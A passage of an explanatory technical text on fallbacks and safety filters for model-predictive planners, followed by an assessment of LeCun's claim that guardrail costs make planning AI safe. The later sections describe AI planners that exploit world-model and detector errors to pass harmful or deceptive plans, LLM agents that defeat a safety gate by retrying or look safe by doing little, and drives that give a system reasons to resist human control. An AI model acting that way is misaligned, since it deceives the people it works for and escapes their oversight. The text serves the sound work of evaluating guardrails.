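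The car that has to stop within 30 m shows how much the choice matters. The table assumes that it executes the first action of its plan and that every later solve fails:

| Fallback | Result | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last command | Crosses the line at 10 m/s | After more than a few failures, or during a manoeuvre |
| Brake at once | Stops after 11 m, well short of the line | If an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance |
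| Continue the previous plan | Stops at the line | If the surroundings change or model errors build up |

Repeating a command is reasonable for a single failure. At 17 m/s, the highest speed in the flights with *ISB-NMPC*, the quadrotor travels 34 cm in one control step but 3.4 m in ten. Switching to a level hover doesn't stop it immediately either, because a level quadrotor has no sideways thrust. Only air resistance slows it down unless the flight controller tilts it against its motion. This gradual slowing is acceptable in open sky but not near a wall.

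Braking can turn a car's safe manoeuvre into a collision. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 8 m from an obstacle, and has begun a swerve that would avoid it. If it abandons the swerve and brakes at 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(100 − 80) ≈ 4.5 m/s. It can't brake fully and swerve at the same time, because full braking uses all the grip that the tyres need for steering.

The previous plan contains the rest of the swerve, so the controller can fall back on it. This worked well for Numerow and colleagues on a fixed race track, but in traffic the old plan can become unsafe within one control step.

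A fallback needs the same check as a new plan. The program can simulate the solver's plan, the shifted old plan and full braking, and execute the first that passes. If none passes, a collision may be unavoidable, and the program needs a separate rule for choosing the least harmful action.

### Filtering the final action

A program can check only the next action, rather than the whole plan, if it can identify the states from which a violation is unavoidable. The Hamilton-Jacobi reachability values that Didier and colleagues used provide this information. In *DualGuard MPPI*, Borquez, Raus and colleagues (2025) compute these values for the worst disturbance within set limits. Their value, V, is positive in safe states, the opposite of Didier and colleagues' sign convention.

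For the car approaching the line, ignoring disturbances, V behaves like the remaining distance minus the stopping distance. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the line, V is 2, and any action is allowed. At the same speed and 10 m from the line, V is zero, and only full braking stops the car in time. A least restrictive filter leaves the planner's action unchanged while V is positive and otherwise replaces it with the safest action.

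With control steps of finite length, the filter has to act slightly earlier. At 10.5 m, V is 0.5, but one more step of cruising takes the car to 9.5 m, where it can no longer stop in time, so in this example the filter needs a margin of 1 m.

DualGuard applies the filter in two places. While MPPI simulates its random plans, the filter corrects every action that would take the robot out of the safe region, so all the rollouts are safe and contribute to the result. MPPI then averages the plans. The average of safe plans can still lead to a collision, as with the van, so DualGuard also filters the averaged plan's first action before the robot executes it. The rest of the averaged plan stays unfiltered and becomes the starting point for the next round.

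Borquez and colleagues compared DualGuard with Shield-MPPI, a 2023 method by Yin, Dawson, Fan and Tsiotras. Shield-MPPI adds a cost to rollouts that break a barrier condition, then adjusts the averaged action to satisfy the condition. Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, describe the adjustment as a quadratic program and report that it kept the car on the track in aggressive racing. Borquez and colleagues call the adjustment an approximate repair. For the comparison, they built their own version of Shield-MPPI with V as the barrier function.

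In their first simulation, a car moved at a constant 2 m/s through a 10 m square with 40 round obstacles. It had 20 seconds to reach a goal in each of 100 runs. The penalties in the table apply either to rollouts that hit an obstacle or, more strictly, to rollouts that reach a state from which a collision is unavoidable:

| Planner | Collisions, 1,000 samples | Timeouts, 1,000 samples | Collisions, 60 samples | Timeouts, 60 samples |
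|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, obstacle penalty | 50% | 1% | 89% | 0% |
| MPPI, stricter penalty | 7% | 21% | 36% | 21% |
| Obstacle penalty and final filter | 0% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Stricter penalty and final filter | 0% | 26% | 0% | 45% |
| Shield-MPPI | 0% | 17% | 0% | 36% |
| DualGuard | 0% | 1% | 0% | 4% |

Filtering only the final action prevented every collision, but the car often failed to arrive. This filter doesn't improve the plans, so MPPI can keep steering towards an obstacle while the filter keeps turning the car away. Filtering the rollouts as well gives MPPI better plans to average. The comparison didn't test filtering only the rollouts, so it doesn't show how often averaging alone would have caused a collision.

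A simulated quadrotor with random errors in its actions was harder to control. DualGuard had no collisions in 100 runs but ran out of time in 25 of them. Shield-MPPI ran out of time in 10 but collided in 21. An approximate repair can therefore be much less effective at preventing collisions than a filter that switches to the safest action.

Borquez and colleagues then drove a miniature car around a track at up to 1.4 m/s. Each planner drew 1,000 samples of 100 steps, 50 times a second. The two planners that relied only on penalties failed at a tight corner. The other four stayed on the track. DualGuard was the fastest, averaging 1.10 m/s over three laps, compared with 1.03 or 1.04 m/s for the rest. It needed 2.5 ms of computation per control step instead of about 1.8 ms, well within the 20 ms available.

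Each planner ran only once, on one track, and Borquez and colleagues say that more tuning might have allowed the penalty-only planners to finish. The experiment still shows that the filter can work on a real car whose motion differs from the model. The reachability calculation allowed for errors of up to 0.1 m/s in each direction, so the guarantee holds only while the real errors stay within that range.

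The method needs explicit equations of motion and a calculation done in advance for each environment, so it suits a fixed race track much better than a street with moving vehicles.

### Signs of trouble in operation

A good fallback hides the planner's failures, since a car can have no collisions even while its solver fails more often every week. The program should therefore record how often it uses each fallback and for how many steps in a row. A rising rate suggests that conditions now differ from those in the tests, for example because the roads are busier or the brakes have worn.

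Stalling is another sign. The planners with only a final filter stalled in the obstacle test. When a filter intervenes repeatedly in the same place, the planner's route usually conflicts with what the filter allows.

Oscillation between two plans is harder to detect, because every plan may pass its check. Suppose the objective value is 20.0 for a plan that passes left of the van and 20.1 for one that passes right, and small changes in the measurements keep reversing which is lower. The car steers left, then right, and continues straight towards the van. Once it is too close to swerve, it can only brake. If every plan ended at a standstill, the car stops in time and the oscillation is recorded as another stall; otherwise, the car may hit the van.

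The cost rule of Allan and colleagues limits switching between sides. After one step to the left, the rest of the left plan might cost 19.5, and a plan to the right could replace it only if it cost no more than that. A program can also record which side of the van each plan passes on and count the changes.

### Checking with the same learned model

Checking a plan with the planner's own model catches any constraint violation introduced by the solver or the averaging, but not one caused by an error in the model. If a learned model overestimates how far a plan stays from the van, simulating the plan again with the same model gives the same wrong distance, and the plan passes.

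A second model can help, but the two may make the same mistakes, as the members of an ensemble may. In the earlier example with 300 unsafe plans, an equally accurate second model that shares half of its error variance with the first would still pass about 18% of the unsafe plans that the first wrongly passed. The round-trip check by Tian and colleagues is partly independent of the world model, but it is trained on the same recorded data.

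The accuracy of the check matters too. Ezeji and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights to estimate whether a plan satisfies its constraints. They use the estimate to give rollouts with low scores less weight in MPPI, and suggest that a runtime guard could switch to a simple, formally verified controller when the estimate falls too low. But on flights not used in training, the network explained only 8% of the variation in constraint violations.

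That estimate was accurate enough for weighting many rollouts, and the planner had fewer collisions than ordinary MPPI in the most complex scenes. A guard checks a single plan, so it needs a much more accurate estimate.

A learned model also makes other parts of the loop harder. DINO-WM predicts the state only after each block of five actions, so a program can't check the states in between by choosing a shorter time step. The claim that the car can stop safely at the end of the plan also becomes a model prediction.

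At least one part of the check should therefore not depend on the learned model. A car can measure the distance to the nearest object ahead with a range sensor and compare it with the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is a cautious estimate of its braking deceleration. This rule covers only what is directly in front of the car, but an error in the learned model can't make it pass an unsafe plan.

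## Judging the claim that guardrail costs make an AI system safe

In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun proposes building general AI systems as planners. An assistant of this kind would search for the answers and actions with the lowest predicted cost, including a penalty for harm. Such a system can break its guardrails in the same ways as the car breaks the 3 m rule, and many harms are much harder to define than a distance.

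### What LeCun proposes

The system turns its sensor data into an abstract description of the present. A learned world model predicts how this description would change under an imagined sequence of actions. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives score every predicted state. An optimizer looks for the actions that minimize these objectives. LeCun writes that this "is identical to Model Predictive Control" and leaves the choice of solver open.

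Longer tasks need several levels of planning. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport, and a lower level plans how to get a taxi. Each level's predicted state becomes the goal for the level below, and each level has its own guardrails.

LeCun defines the guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and concludes that they can make AI systems "safe by construction". He contrasts this with large language models, which he considers uncontrollable, and wants safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". But in the same lecture he lists planning with inaccurate world models and learning the cost modules as unsolved problems. So the fairest reading is that the design would be safe once researchers solved these problems.

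By late 2026, published tests covered only parts of the design. Researchers had used world models such as DINO-WM and JEPA-WM to plan short simulated tasks, mostly without guardrails. The closest things to a guardrail were the forbidden disk in the TierCEM test and the hazard zones in Younger's robot simulation, and neither involved several levels of planning or an abstract harm. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun still describes planning with a world model as a research goal and says that advanced AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. Neither speaker mentions guardrails.

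### What the design gets right

A designer can read a guardrail and change it without retraining the whole system. For example, the designer can increase the required distance from people from 3 m to 4 m and leave the world model unchanged, because it only predicts. In a system that learned the rule through training, the distance is not stored in any one place, and further training to change it could change other behaviour too. "Immutable" presumably means that the AI system can't alter the cost, though its designers can.

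A program can also check a finished plan against the guardrail and refuse to execute it. A system that maps each observation directly to an action gives no comparable warning of what will happen several steps later. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that separate parts also make failures easier to trace. An engineer can check whether the prediction was wrong, the cost left something out or the planner chose badly.

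The design can also account for uncertainty, because LeCun allows the world model to predict several possible outcomes. Suppose plan A always has a cost of 2, while plan B has a cost of 1 plus a 1% chance of a guardrail cost of 50. B's average cost is 1.5, so a planner that minimizes the average chooses B. A planner that minimizes the worst case compares 2 with 51 and chooses A. But if the model predicts a broad enough range of outcomes, a worst-case planner may find a terrible one for every plan and have no acceptable plan left.

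### Where the claim breaks down

An immutable cost is a fixed function that scores each plan, but it does not guarantee that the solver finds a plan with a good score. The 3 m rule never changed in the earlier examples, but solvers still returned plans that went through the van.

One of LeCun's own arguments against language models raises the same problem. If each word of an answer has a probability e of being wrong, LeCun calculates that an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. The same formula gave a 44% chance of at least one failed solve in ten seconds of driving. It overstates the danger, because a planner can often recover from a failed solve by replanning. Language models can sometimes correct earlier mistakes too, so the formula alone doesn't show that either design is safer.

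Safety also depends on how the system combines its objectives. LeCun writes in one place that the system minimizes its objectives and in another that it must satisfy them, but does not say how to resolve conflicts between them. If the system adds the guardrails to the task cost, they are soft constraints and every violation has a finite penalty.

Suppose an assistant has to finish a report, and each hour of delay adds 1 to a plan's cost. A guardrail network estimates the probability that a plan exposes private data, and the designer adds 50 times this estimate to the cost. A plan that certainly exposes the data but saves 60 hours then has a lower cost than one that protects it. The network's output can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed 50, however much data the plan exposes. A larger weight helps only if the designer knows the most that a violation could gain, which is hard to know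 for an assistant with open-ended tasks. The designer could instead reject every plan with an estimated probability above 1%, but then the system needs a fallback for when it rejects them all.

**Why more search is not enough.** A longer search is more likely to find a safe plan if one exists, but it is also more likely to find a harmful plan that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Suppose one random plan in 1,000 is really safe, and one in 10,000 is harmful but looks safe because of a model error. The planner rejects all the others. Suppose also that the harmful plans serve the task better, so the planner chooses one whenever it has found one:

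| Plans searched | No plan passes | Executes a safe plan | Executes a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 37% | 63% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The chance of executing a safe plan peaks at about 72%, with 2,400 plans, and more computing time beyond that point lowers it. A better model raises the peak. If only one plan in 100,000 wrongly looks safe, the peak is about 95%, with 4,600 plans.

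The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that harmful plans always serve the task better, but the success rate in the Wall test by Tian and colleagues also rose and then fell as the search continued. The program can detect that no plan has passed and use a fallback, but nothing in it signals a problem when a harmful plan passes.

The 3 m rule is easy to compute, but a rule such as "do not deceive" is not, because whether a message deceives depends on what the reader will believe after reading it. The world model would have to predict that belief, and a second network would have to estimate whether the belief is false and whether the system caused it.

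The planner can exploit this network's errors as it exploits those of a world model. Even if the network catches 99% of deceptive messages, about five of 500 deceptive drafts will pass, and the planner will choose one of them if it achieves the goal more easily than an honest message. A range sensor can show that the van's model is wrong, but no such sensor exists for deception, so the designer has to rely on human reviewers or another learned detector.

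LeCun suggests learning costs from observed behaviour, so that the actions people usually take get a low cost. This could capture rules that nobody has written down. However, the learned cost may be high for harmless plans that nobody has tried and low for harmful plans that resemble normal behaviour.

A guardrail can only penalize what the world model's features still contain. LeCun's world models are designed to drop details they can't predict, which he compares, in a conversation with Manyika, to the way the ideal gas law ignores the positions of molecules. This works well for prediction, but *Towards Safe World Models* warns that information irrelevant to the task may still matter for safety. Higher planning levels drop even more detail, so a guardrail at the level of "take a taxi to the airport" can't detect a pedestrian.

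A guardrail's effect can also change while its code stays the same. If a frozen detector uses a particular feature to recognize people, and further training of the world model moves this information to a different feature, the detector no longer recognizes people. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends repeating the safety tests after every update to the world model.

Learning can conflict with the guardrails more directly. In a discussion of curiosity with Manyika, LeCun says a system should try actions whose results it can't predict reliably, so that it can correct its model. But a safe planner should avoid those actions if they might do harm. Learning in a simulator or a closed test area would reduce the conflict, but only for situations the designers can reproduce there.

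### What a satisfied guardrail shows

Besides harms that the model underestimates, *Towards Safe World Models* describes harms that the designers left out of the guardrail. For example, a robot whose guardrail covers only collisions may satisfy it fully and still press too hard on an object or drop it.

A system can keep its average cost within a limit and still have rare disasters. A budget of 0.1 per run on the average cost allows a cost of 0.1 in every run, but also a cost of 100 in one run out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. The survey's argument is logical rather than empirical, so it does not show how often guardrails fail in these ways.

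Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of AI systems that plan with learned models, separately argues that LeCun's proposal would fall short even with a perfect solver and a perfect world model, because nobody knows what the cost should be. The 2022 paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible built-in drives. In Byrnes's view, such drives give a system reasons to resist human control, and the paper devotes only a few phrases to the drives that should make it kind. If designers trained a network to recognize contented people, for example, the system might score well by keeping people drugged and grateful. Byrnes does not think that the right cost is hopelessly complicated. He guesses that the human equivalent would fit into hundreds or a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but says that nobody knows what those lines are. LeCun's lecture gives a general reply, that designers can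 proceed by trial and error in closed test environments and that societies already know how to set objectives for people and institutions through laws. Legislators do also correct their mistakes, but a guardrail has to judge an unforeseen plan before the system acts, while courts can interpret a law after an unforeseen case has occurred.

### Guardrails for language-model agents

The nearest evidence outside robotics comes from agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks with software tools or in simulated homes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents become safer when a language model, acting as a world model, describes the likely consequences of their actions and estimates the risk.

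They compared three arrangements. In one, the agent had no predictions. In another, it could ask for a prediction and ignore the answer. In the third, a gate checked proposed actions, blocked those with a high predicted risk and sent the agent back to revise them. The table gives the results in this order. The scores for digital office tasks run from 0 to 100, and the last column is the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety:

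| Agent | Safety, office tasks | Completion, office tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

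The gate raised the safety scores of all four agents on the office tasks. Optional predictions helped little, and two agents scored lower with them. On the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited from the gate.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen without predictions in three comparisons and got safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never used the prediction tool, but its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the tool was available. Either offering the tool changed its behaviour or the score varies by several points between runs. The gate's gains of 6 to 10 points for three agents on the office tasks are more convincing than its gain of 2.7 points for Gemini.

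Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Many had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are harmless, just as unsafe steps are rare in robot data. Several models also got worse when predicting more than one action ahead.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the explanations that the gate sent to the agent with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that the system doesn't use the predictions faithfully. A narrower conclusion is also possible, because the gate kept the original risk verdict and could still block risky actions without a useful explanation.

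With the verdicts reversed as well, Qwen scored 90.1 on safety but only 13.7 on completion, and Gemini scored perfectly on safety but 4.7 on completion. These agents looked safe because they accomplished very little, like the CEM planner that never reached its goal.

Letting the gate try out each action in a separate copy of the environment, instead of predicting its result, did not solve the problem either. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with predictions. Checking one action at a time can miss harm that results from later actions.

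One household task shows how repeated attempts can defeat a gate. An agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predicted risk was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though the strip was still live. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

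These agents propose an action and revise it a few times, whereas the optimizer in LeCun's design would search through many plans for the lowest cost. The study therefore tests the step that checks a plan but hardly tests the search. A stronger search would probably find more of the predictor's errors.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for a similar gate. The system achieved a safety performance of over 97.6% on two benchmarks for agents that operate a computer. On one of them, it also improved task performance by 21.4% over guardrails that judge only the immediate action. The two studies used different tasks and compared their gates with different alternatives, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a gate can help, but its benefit has to be measured for each agent and each kind of task.

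### What an assessor should ask

An assessor should ask exactly what the system does when it finds no acceptable plan, and for evidence that this fallback is safe in the states where the system would use it. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues published lets the agent try again up to a maximum number of times, but does not specify an action if every attempt fails. Stopping can do harm. For example, a software agent that stops after withdrawing money from one account but before paying it into another leaves the transfer half finished. The assessor should also ask how often the system uses the fallback, because *Towards Safe World Models* warns that frequent safe stops can make a planner look better than it is.

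The developer should be able to say whether the guardrail is a hard limit or a penalty that enough task reward can outweigh. If it is a penalty, the assessor needs to know how large a gain in task reward would lead the system to accept a violation. One test is to multiply the task reward by ten or a hundred and see whether the system begins to break the rule.

**How often do solves fail?** The developer should measure the failure rate on the computer and with the time limit that the system will have in use, and report it per solve and per task, along with the longest run of failures. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents with a gate used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) on the office tasks as agents without predictions. To save money on tokens, an operator may reduce the number of checks or attempts, and the rate measured earlier would no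 longer apply.

**Who checks the plan, and with which model?** A checker that shares the planner's model or training data may make the same errors, but a different model is not necessarily better. In the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the same model acted and predicted, and the gate raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points. The gain was only 2.7 points with Gemini as the predictor and 3.7 with DeepSeek. The assessor should therefore ask how many harmful plans the checker catches, how many of the planner's own errors it misses, and whether any check uses an independent measurement, such as the car's range sensor.

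To see how violations change with search effort, the developer can run the same tasks with the normal amount of search and with three, ten and thirty times as much, then count predicted and executed violations. If both fall, the solver was missing safe plans. If predicted violations fall while executed violations rise, the search is exploiting errors in the model or the guardrail. If neither changes, there may be no safe plan. Faster hardware can increase the search effort of a system already in use without any change to its guardrails, so an approval should state the largest search effort tested.
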